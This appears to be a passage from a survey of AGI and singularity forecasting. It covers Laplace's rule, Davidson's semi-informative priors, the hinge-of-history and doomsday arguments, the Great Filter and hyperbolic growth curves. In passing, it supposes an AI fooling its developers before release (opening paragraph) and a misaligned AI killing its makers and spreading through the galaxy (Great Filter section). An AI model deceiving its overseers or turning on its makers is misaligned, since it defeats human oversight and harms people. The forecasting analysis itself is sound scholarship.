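The more serious objection is that the draws should not be independent. People who think alignment is hard also tend to think that failures will be hard to correct. They may well be right, since a system that can fool its developers before release can probably fool them afterwards. A simulation that combines an optimist's figure for one step with a pessimist's for the next represents a view that hardly anybody holds. In the ten-step example, separate draws give an average of 2.8%. If the simulation instead draws once per run whether the problem is easy or hard, and uses that for all ten steps, the average is 17.5%.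 Carlsmith had tried a rough simulation of his own, and noted that sampling narrowed his range of answers but missed some of the correlations.

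## Starting probabilities from past failures and comparison classes

The forecasts in the previous section relied on judgements about AI at every step. Another approach starts with a prior, which is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. Here, that evidence is about the technology itself, and forecasters use it afterwards to adjust the prior. The priors in this section are based on how long people have tried to build human-level AI without succeeding, and how often comparable efforts have succeeded.

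### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Using the observed frequency would give a probability of 100% after just three sunrises, which is far too confident. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first observation.

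A billiard table shows what follows. Roll one ball and leave it where it stops. Its position stands for the unknown chance. Each later ball is a trial, which succeeds if the ball stops to the left of the first one. Suppose n later balls have all stopped to the right. There are now n + 1 balls on the table, and the next one can stop in any of n + 2 places in the order. All orders are equally likely, and only one of those places is to the left of the first ball. So after n failures and no successes:

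P(success on the next trial) = 1/(n + 2)

This is the plain frequency for someone who had already seen one success and one failure before the real trials began.

According to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Laplace calculated odds of about 1,826,251 to 1 that the sun would rise again, based on 5,000 years of sunrises. Anyone who knows why the sun rises should give a very different answer, because they no longer consider every possible chance of a sunrise equally likely.

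Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI. He was working at Open Philanthropy, and he defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI research, as a failed trial. That made 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing for sixteen more years was

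65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson ran this calculation to argue against it. Someone at Dartmouth in 1956 who followed the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. They would have given seventy years of failure only a 1 in 71 chance. The rule leaves out what people already knew then, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Only failures lower the rule's estimate, so one that starts this high is still too high after decades of them.

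The choice of trial length is arbitrary, but it also affects the answer. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. If an event has never happened in n years, the corrected rule gives a chance of m/(n + m) that it happens in the next m years, regardless of trial length.

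Laplace's rule also doesn't determine when to start counting, and defensible starting dates give very different results. If the count begins in 1800, the rule gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036. If it begins in 2000, roughly when a very large budget could first buy as much computing power as the brain has by some estimates, the chance is 43%.

The assumption that all chances are equally likely is also hard to defend. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that it gives a chance between 0 and 0.0001 the same probability as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many things happen only rarely, so their chances fall in the first interval, but it is much harder to think of a reason for a chance to fall in the second.

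### Davidson's four choices

Davidson keeps the basic method but makes the hidden choices explicit. A forecaster has to choose when to start counting, what counts as a trial, how probable success was on the first trial, and how quickly failures should change that probability. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures:

P(success on the next trial) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which measures how firmly the forecaster held the original view. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, a hundred failures lower it to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson mostly sets v to 1, which gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2 and v is 1.

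The first-trial probability affects the result most. Davidson chooses it by comparing AGI with four reference classes, which are sets of past or current cases that can supply a base rate.

| Reference class | What Davidson takes from it | First-trial probability, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
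| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Of ten candidates, fewer than 0.5 should arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians resolve an open one with a chance of about 1/170 a year | About 1/170 |

He considers the first class the most informative and the mathematical conjectures the least informative, though they have the best data. The first class is obviously biased, since a list of famous successes leaves out the fields that failed. He tries to allow for this in his conservative estimate by giving AGI only a 25% chance in its first hundred years. He settles on 1/300, but calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

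In Davidson's model, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that AGI would take a median of 299 years of effort, with a long tail beyond that. This can be a reasonable belief even if research doesn't consist of separate trials. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the prior "useless" because nobody can identify a "first trial" of AGI, let alone give it a sensible probability. That objection is stronger against the 299-year figure, which comes from loose analogies.

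Another objection, from a comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, is that technology improves, so success should become more likely over time. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so early success is very unlikely. After about fifty years, these models agreed with his simple one to within a factor of two if both gave the same chance of success in the first century. They agree because he makes no assumption about how many steps remain. If someone knew that three independent problems were still unsolved, the chance of success by 2036 would fall from 20% to 0.8%, using Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability for each problem.

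### Years, researchers and computing power

Davidson estimated about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted each calendar year from 1956 as a trial and set the first-trial probability at 1/300. But a year in which thousands of people work on AI surely counts for more than one in which a few dozen do, so he also tried two other ways of defining a trial.

One definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI so far. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If each researcher-year counted equally while the field grew exponentially, nearly all the probability would fall within a period of about twenty years, which is far more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. He set the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, would give the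 same answer as using calendar years as trials. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11% a year, so each year contained more trials, and the chance by 2036 rose to 8%.

The other kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop a single AI system. To link this to research, Davidson used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. The computing needed had halved about five and a half times while total researcher-years had roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. He also tried first-trial probabilities based on the computation in a human childhood and in the whole of evolution. His central figure with computing trials was 15%, because he expected spending to rise and prices to fall quickly up to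 2036.

Davidson combined the models by giving each a weight as of 1956 and then updating the weights by Bayes' rule. A model loses weight if the failures that followed were unlikely under it. For example, suppose Laplace's rule and the 1/300 model started with weights of 50% each. Seventy years of failure had a probability of 1.4% under Laplace's rule and 81% under the 1/300 model, so the weight on Laplace's rule would fall to under 2%. Davidson's central estimate put 30% on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible.

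| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) states the same central forecast in dates, with a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median later than 2100.

Davidson made these forecasts in 2021 using 2020 inputs, and he deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. He also calculated that his central figure for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI. Part of the fall comes from having fewer years left. Most of the rest comes from the researcher and computing models, which assign many trials to the early 2020s and so add more failures if AGI doesn't arrive.

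### From 2.6% to 50%

The calendar-year version is easy to bring up to date. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years since 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370. The chance of failing for ten more years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, and again nearly everything cancels:

P(AGI within ten years) = 1 − 369/379 ≈ 2.6%

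Most people who follow AI would say that recent progress should raise this probability. A probability of 10/379 is odds of 10 to 369. By Bayes' rule, raising those odds to 1 to 1 takes evidence that is about 37 times as probable if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. The table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities.

| First-trial probability | Davidson's 2021 figure for 2036 | Next ten years, after 70 failures | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
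|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 12 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 17 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 37 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 107 |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 307 |

A likelihood ratio of 37 is hard to reach but plausible. Six independent observations, each twice as probable if AGI is near as if it is not, give a combined ratio of 64. The observations do have to be independent, and ten test scores that all rose because developers trained larger models are closer to one observation than to ten.

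No evidence can have a probability above 1, so a ratio of 37 requires the evidence to have a probability of at most about 2.7% if AGI is more than ten years away. Rapid progress in the 2020s might well meet this strict requirement if AGI is a century or more off. Under this prior, "more than ten years away" mostly means very far away, because there is an 83% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before the end of 2100.

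Dates in between are harder to rule out. The same prior gives 2.5% to the decade after next, almost as much as to the next one. If rapid progress is equally probable whether AGI comes in 2035 or 2045, observing it raises the probability of both decades by the same proportion, and the next decade can't get much above 50% even if the evidence eliminates every later date. So a confident forecast of AGI within the next decade needs evidence about how much work remains as well as evidence that AI is improving. Davidson deliberately left out both kinds. In 2021 he thought such evidence counted against AGI in the next few years, because AI systems were nowhere near able to run a company or do scientific research. That judgement is now more out of date than the rest of his report, and replacing it requires measurements of AI progress.

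### Choosing the comparison

The reference-class problem is that every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and probability theory has no rule for choosing among them. Davidson's reviewers suggested several classes that he hadn't used. One was based on the time from first idea to working machine, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Another was wildly ambitious ancient goals such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply.

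Scientists have achieved many of their central aims within a century or so, and the human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible. If AI is like other ambitious technologies, a first-trial probability of 1/300 may even be too low. But the same argument applies to every other technology in the class. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* listed mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Applying a prior to all such projects is a good way to test it. If ten started together, a first-trial probability of 1/300 for each would give about 0.3 expected successes in the first decade, which seems believable. A probability of 1/50 would give about 1.7, which is too many given how slowly such technologies arrive.

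Other people compare AI with the start of a new era of growth, like the arrival of farming or industry. There are so few of these that adding or removing one changes the base rate a lot. Davidson counts two and spreads the chance of another in proportion to technological progress, so a modern year counts for much more than an ancient one. If all years count equally, the long stretches of history in which nothing happened dominate the estimate. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work, then gives a chance of about 0.2% by 2036, almost regardless of the first-trial probability. When years are weighted by technological progress, the same start gives 3.1% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, not far below the original 4.2%.

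Many sceptics would class the singularity with failed prophecies. People, including early AI researchers, have often announced that the world was about to be transformed. If someone lists a hundred such predictions and none came true, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of about 1%. However, such a list leaves out the successes, because people think of a prediction as a technology once it has come true. Flying to the Moon, for example, was an ancient ambition, and astronauts landed there in 1969.

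Davidson considers the related worry that his method would make the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone too likely. He answers that those cases call for different inputs, because people have been trying for much longer, hardly any researchers work on them now, and there is much more reason to think they are impossible. This is a fair answer, but it relies on knowledge of the subject. The more a forecaster explains why AI is unlike alchemy, the more the result depends on an opinion about AI rather than on the base rate. Davidson uses several comparison classes and weighs them by relevance, which makes those opinions explicit but still depends on them.

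### Who has to prove what

People who argue about who bears the burden of proof are often disagreeing about a prior. The last column of the ratio table shows how strong the evidence must be to bring each starting probability to even odds. Someone who starts from 1/50 needs evidence with a ratio of 12, and someone who starts from 1/3000 needs 307. Davidson thinks starting probabilities outside this range would be difficult to justify, but even within it, the strength of evidence two people require can differ by a factor of 25.

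People usually put the burden of proof on believers because AGI would have enormous effects, and enormous effects are rare. Davidson bases his limit of 1/130 on this rarity, since the chance of AGI in a given year can't exceed the chance of any transformative development. But this is only an upper limit, and he argues that failure so far doesn't justify a very low figure either. On the calendar-year model, seventy failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Someone whose figure is far below his must have believed, before AI research began, that AGI would take many hundreds or thousands of years, and they need to justify that belief too.

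Davidson's prior covers only the arrival of AGI, not an intelligence explosion afterwards, so Thorstad's demand for better evidence of an explosion is a separate matter. Others get a much lower prior by starting from how unlikely it is that our own century is special.

### Another year without it

Toby Ord presented Laplace's rule in a seminar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford as a prior for events that have never happened. Under this rule, credence that an event is about to happen falls steadily as time passes without it. Each year without human-level AI should, it seems, lower a forecaster's credence in it, but how much depends on when the forecaster expected it to arrive.

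Commenters in a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, started with a 90% credence that AI is possible and would eventually arrive. They then calculated how much of that credence should remain if AI had still not arrived by various dates. The answers below differ only in how the commenters spread the expected arrival over time.

| Expected arrival | None by 2030 | None by 2050 | None by 2070 | None by 2099 |
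|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year from 2000 to 2100, equally likely | 86% | 82% | 73% | 8% |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 10 years | 90% | 82% | 17% | 0.03% |
| Constant chance each year, average wait 50 years | 83% | 77% | 69% | 55% |
| Five steps in a row, average total 50 years | 88% | 80% | 61% | 22% |

In every row, the credence barely changes until the period in which the forecaster expected success. It is therefore fair to mock people who were confident that AI would arrive in the 1960s, but their mistake is little evidence against someone who always expected a long wait. Even a forecaster who began with a 20% credence that AGI was impossible, and otherwise gave it a 1/300 chance of arriving each year, would have raised that credence only to 23% after 64 years of failure.

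The table shows credence that AI will ever arrive. Credence that it will arrive in the next ten years can rise even as this falls. In the first row, the ten-year credence is 9% in 2000 and, if there is still no AI, 16% in 2050 and 32% in 2080. Each year without AI makes it a little less likely that AI will ever come, but the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. This depends on having a deadline, and without one both credences fall. Davidson argues that nobody should have a deadline unless they know something about the technology, because otherwise they would grow more confident after centuries of failure.

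In Davidson's calendar-year model, the probability of AGI falls very slowly as years pass without it. The seventieth such year lowers the chance of AGI in the following decade from 2.646% to 2.639%. Evidence only 1.003 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't would offset that drop, so what researchers learned during the year matters far more than its ending without AGI.

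## Arguments from our place in history

Davidson's prior is based on how long people have worked on AI, while other arguments start from the fact that we are alive now. If a singularity this century would determine what happens for billions of years, people alive today are in an extraordinary position among everyone who will ever live. Some philosophers think this is a reason to doubt the singularity. Similar reasoning has led others to conclude that humanity will probably end soon.

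### A random draw from all of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) argues that this is quite unlikely. MacAskill disputes, among others, a view he associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On this view, an AI may improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks, and its goals, or those of whoever controls it, then determine the whole future.

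MacAskill calls a time influential if someone can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, instead of investing them for later. How influential a time is depends partly on what people know. A century could therefore contain a singularity without being very influential if nobody alive could affect how it went.

MacAskill's prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers in their reference class. If civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he suggested a value for n of a million, or 100,000 if we count only the first tenth of those centuries. The table applies Bayes' rule to several values of n.

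| Centuries in all | Prior for ours | After evidence with a ratio of 100 | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 111 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 111,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 1.1 million |

For comparison, MacAskill says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual significance threshold has a ratio of about 3, and that a ratio of 100 counts as "decisive". The case for an imminent singularity is mostly informal arguments, and he doesn't see how they could be thousands of times stronger than a good trial.

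He also thinks false alarms limit the ratio. People who lived through the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars could have found good reasons to think theirs was the decisive time. If 1% of ordinary centuries look decisive to the people in them, the real hinge is at most 100 times as likely to look decisive as an ordinary century is.

A low prior isn't always a problem. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe it when we see it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is like the perfect order, because bad reasoning on our part is a fairly probable alternative explanation. Anyone who rejects the claim must also reject the story about superintelligence that implies it.

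### Priors that favour early times

Toby Ord replied under the 2019 post that the uniform prior was the wrong choice. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once. If each century has the same chance of such an event, provided none has happened before, the event is more likely to come early than late.

Nobody knows the chance of a pivotal event in a given century, so Ord estimated it with the rule of succession. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event, which makes the chance of one in the next century about 1 in 2,000. A variant he prefers gives 1 in 4,000. He then argued for measuring time in human lives instead of years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the chance rises to 1 in 20, or 1 in 40 with the variant. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 2 would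 raise the chance from 1 in 20 to 10%.

MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. Under it, the first person ever to live would be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. Also, if there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives the three a combined probability of only ¾. He also objected that the rule's answer depends on the starting date, as it does for AGI.

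Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit superlatives in general. He would use it only where the total population is radically unknown or where an event cannot happen again once it has happened. He objected that MacAskill's prior is too strong, because it makes extinction or lock-in next century almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence. A commenter added that a uniform prior would have made it very surprising for people to reach the Moon so early in their history. Another replied that a prior like Ord's would have made it surprising that they took so long.

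MacAskill estimates the probability that ours is the most influential of all times, while Ord estimates the probability that a certain kind of event will happen soon. A singularity is an event, so Ord's question is closer to the one forecasters ask. However, his 1 in 20 covers every kind of pivotal event, including a nuclear war that ends civilisation, so the probability of one involving AI must be smaller.

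### A future that might be short

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, accepts the self-sampling assumption for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the prior tiny. He argues that if N is the number of centuries from ours onward, and we don't know N, the probability that ours is the most influential of them is the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N.

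Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, and a 90% chance that civilisation lasts a million centuries more. The prior probability that ours is the most influential century left is then slightly above 10%, because in the 10% case it is the only one left. Dividing 1 by the expected number of centuries, about 900,000, would wrongly give a prior of 1 in 900,000.

MacAskill avoided this by restating his claim. In a 2020 note added to the post, he said the claim to assess is that ours is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. Mogensen objects that this isn't what Parfit meant. Parfit thought our time was decisive because we might not survive it, whereas anyone who knew MacAskill's version was true would know that humanity would survive for a very long time.

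Mogensen's correction therefore helps only some superintelligence scenarios. A catastrophe that leaves no observers makes the future short, so the self-sampling assumption doesn't count against it. A singularity that leads to a vast civilisation still has MacAskill's low prior, and so does one in which AI kills everyone and fills the galaxy with its successors, if those successors count as observers.

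MacAskill also argues from past trends that later people will probably be more influential than we are. People's influence has grown with their knowledge. Nobody in 1600, for example, could have worked on the risks of AI. Mogensen points out that the same trend makes us more influential than everyone before us, which is itself improbable on the self-sampling assumption. MacAskill's argument mainly concerns whether to spend money now or save it. Future people might use money better than we do even if the singularity comes before they are born.

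### What we already know about our century

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the chance that this is the most important century at 15–30%. His *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) starts from a count much like MacAskill's, but he argues that we shouldn't treat ourselves as a random draw when we already know so much about our position.

Some of the relevant evidence has nothing to do with AI. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, we are among its earliest members. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and Karnofsky thinks it can't keep growing at the current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. He thinks it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance of beginning within the next 100. Either way, each century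 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for launching it.

He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. Raising a probability from 1 in 1,000 to between 15% and 30% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio between about 180 and 430.

The gap between Karnofsky and MacAskill is smaller than it first seems. MacAskill accepts that rapid growth and our early position are substantial evidence, and after considering them he puts his credence between 0.1% and 1%. If we start from Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000 and multiply the odds by 100, MacAskill's limit, the result is about 9%. Karnofsky could defend even 15% only if fewer than about one in 180 ordinary centuries produced evidence this convincing, and nobody has a good count of how often that has happened.

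Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), also argues that our era is unusual even if progress is slow. If expansion into the galaxy takes another 100,000 years, that date would still look the same as 2100 on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and we would still be living near the start of something enormous. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a theory must be wrong if it makes our era unusual, but a weaker one to doubts that this century in particular is special, since it is only one of a thousand centuries in that period.

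### The doomsday argument

The same sampling assumption can be used to predict that humanity will end soon. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised this "doomsday argument" but didn't publish it, according to *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, and the philosopher John Leslie took it up. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* explains it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. If you draw ball number 7 from one of them, you should be almost certain that it came from the urn with ten, because drawing a 7 is 100,000 times as likely with that urn.

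To apply this to people, suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and that you give the smaller total a credence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so you are roughly the 100-billionth. If you are equally likely to be anyone in your world, the probability of having exactly that position is 1 in 200 billion in the small world and 1 in 200 trillion in the large one. The ratio is 1,000, so:

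new odds = (1 ÷ 19) × 1,000 = 1,000 to 19

Your credence that humanity is in the small world rises from 5% to 98%, without any new evidence about war, disease or AI.

The self-indication assumption blocks this step. Under this assumption, your existence is evidence for a larger population, because a world with more people is more likely to contain you. The large world has a thousand times as many people, so the odds of the small world first fall from 1:19 to 1:19,000. Learning your position then multiplies them by 1,000, which returns them to 1:19.

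*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects this assumption has to accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. But accepting the assumption also has a strange consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable. Philosophers disagree about which consequences are worse.

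The argument also depends on only one of the two worlds being real. Bostrom (1997) notes in *The Doomsday argument* that it would fail if a short-lived race and a long-lived one both existed. Each would have exactly one 100-billionth member, so knowing your position wouldn't tell you which race you belonged to.

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) describes a second version of the doomsday argument. We seem to live at a crucial time, which would make us among the most important people who ever live. That is improbable for a random person, but less so if few people are still to come. On this argument, we should therefore become more confident that humanity won't outlast the present era. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the first.

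The urn example shows why the self-indication assumption may not be enough to block the argument. The assumption cancels only one factor of 1,000, the one that comes from our early position in the birth order. If importance is a separate random draw, it adds another factor of 1,000. But early people may be important because they are early, as Ord's prior implies, in which case our apparent importance adds little once we know our position.

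The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied similar reasoning to time. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that life, in which case its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) puts our species' total lifespan at between 0.2 million and 8 million years, and concludes that we are unlikely to colonise the galaxy.

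Gott tested the rule on 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993, and its predictions were correct for 94.55% of them. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) grants the rule "a grain of truth" but denies that it works universally. The test shows that the rule can do well on average over a large and varied group, but not that we should use it for a particular leader whose age, health and election date we know.

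If we apply Gott's rule to seventy years of AI research without human-level AI, the chance that this run ends within ten more years is 10/80, or 12.5%. The corrected version of Laplace's rule gives the same answer. Gott's rule uses even less information about AI than Davidson does.

None of these arguments implies that AI would cause doom, and "doom" may not mean death. If the reference class contains only biological humans, a peaceful transition to digital minds would end it just as extinction would. Someone who finds the doomsday argument convincing could therefore take it as support for a singularity, a pandemic or a long decline in the birth rate.

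### Why the sky is quiet

The galaxy is old and contains hundreds of billions of stars, yet we see no sign that anyone has spread across it. The economist Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever prevents dead matter from producing a civilisation that expands visibly through space. At least one step in that process must be very improbable. We may have a long future if that step is one we have already passed, such as the origin of life, but probably not if it is still ahead of us.

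Superintelligence may not be a filter ahead of us, even if every civilisation builds it and dies, because an AI that destroyed its makers could still use the energy of stars and build machines to visit other ones. Karnofsky makes this point about humanity, noting that a misaligned AI could develop its own technology and spread throughout the galaxy. If it did, anyone watching from another star would still see something expanding.

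Suppose 1,000 civilisations in our galaxy reached our level of technology long enough ago for us to see the results, and each had a 1% chance of leading to visible expansion. The probability that none did is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The calculation is the same whether the civilisations expanded themselves or their AIs killed them and then expanded. Seeing no expansion is therefore strong evidence against this combination of assumptions, but it doesn't help us decide whether AI tends to destroy its makers.

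An AI catastrophe can explain why we see no signs of other civilizations only if the AI leaves no visible signs either. The AI might kill its makers and then break down, or have goals that it can achieve on one planet. But this would have to happen almost every time, since a single exception could fill the galaxy. Most arguments that superintelligence is dangerous rest on the premise that more resources are useful for nearly any goal, which is a reason to expect such an AI to expand.

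The silence could also be evidence that superintelligence is impossible, or at least that it never spreads. That inference is strong only if many civilisations have had the chance to build it. Karnofsky takes Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's analysis to mean that intelligent life is very rare and that the hardest steps are probably behind us. If no other civilisation ever built computers, the silence is no evidence about what happens to those that do. Karnofsky says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his view considerably, because whatever had stopped those beings from spreading would probably stop us too.

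The self-indication assumption makes the outlook worse here, although it blocked the doomsday argument. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the assumption favours worlds in which many planets reach our stage, because those worlds contain more observers in our position. If many civilisations reach our stage and none expand visibly, the filter is probably ahead of us. An expanding AI would be visible, so it is a poor candidate for the filter, and the extra probability should go to disasters that leave no visible successor.

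Hanson and his colleagues later pointed out a selection effect. If expanding civilisations travel at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light that would reveal them. New civilisations can't easily arise in places they have already taken, so observers like us mostly find themselves in regions nobody has reached yet. We could then see an empty sky even if expansion driven by superintelligence were fairly common elsewhere.

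## Dating a singularity from long-run growth curves

The priors in the last two sections use very little data. Another approach is to fit an equation to estimates of the world's population or economic output over thousands of years, then extend it into the future. Several of these equations reach infinity within the lifetime of people now alive. Some writers treat the date when an equation reaches infinity as a forecast of when something drastic will happen, though nobody expects an infinite number of people or dollars.

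### Growth that reaches infinity

A quantity grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage every year. At 2% a year it doubles every 35 years. It eventually passes any limit you name, but it is finite on every date.

Growth is faster than exponential if the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest equation for this is:

dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε)

The percentage growth rate is c·x^ε. If ε is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is positive, dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating gives:

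1/x^ε = 1/x₀^ε − ε·c·t

Here x₀ is the size at the start. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at:

T = 1/(ε·c·x₀^ε)

When 1/x^ε reaches zero, x is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity. Since c·x₀^ε is the growth rate at the start, T is 1 divided by ε times that rate. For something that starts out growing at 2% a year:

| ε | Years until infinity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
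| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 |
| 0 | never |

Any positive ε produces a singularity because each doubling is faster than the last by a factor of 2^ε, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When ε is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as with Chalmers's AIs that keep doubling their own speed. The curve is then a hyperbola, and its reciprocal, 1/x, falls in a straight line to zero. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to AI software, but the equation first became famous as a model of human population growth.

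### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* that gave this date for "doomsday". In most species, they reasoned, crowding leads to competition and slows growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at surviving and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from about the time of Christ to 1958, and got:

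N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the authors gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes that the decimal puts doomsday in the middle of November and that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite. He wanted people to pay attention to population growth, and his paper proposed roughly halving the birth rate.

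The table compares the curve with the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For three decades there were more people than the equation implied. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the curve in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and was falling, whereas the equation implied that it would keep rising. The forecast therefore looked good for about 25 years after the growth rate began to fall.

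The curve gives about 480 billion people for the middle of 2026. Li and colleagues noted a month before the predicted doomsday that the population was still finite. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so the cut that the original authors proposed has more or less happened, though without the control mechanism they had in mind.

Yakovenko repeated the fit with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 still fits the years from 1700 to 2000 well, but not the rest of history. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, which would have reached infinity in 3130. The 1960 paper claimed that Elizabeth I could have used its equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, someone fitting a curve in 1700 would have been about 1,100 years off, because the Industrial Revolution was about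 to change the curve.

### Kremer and Hanson on why growth sped up

The failure of the 1960 forecast shows that the trend did not continue as assumed, but it is weaker evidence about why growth had sped up.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993. If each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea that everyone can then use, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. If better technology also produces more food, and people respond by having more surviving children, then nobody gets richer for long and population rises with technology. The percentage growth rate of population is then proportional to its size, which is the equation above with ε equal to 1.

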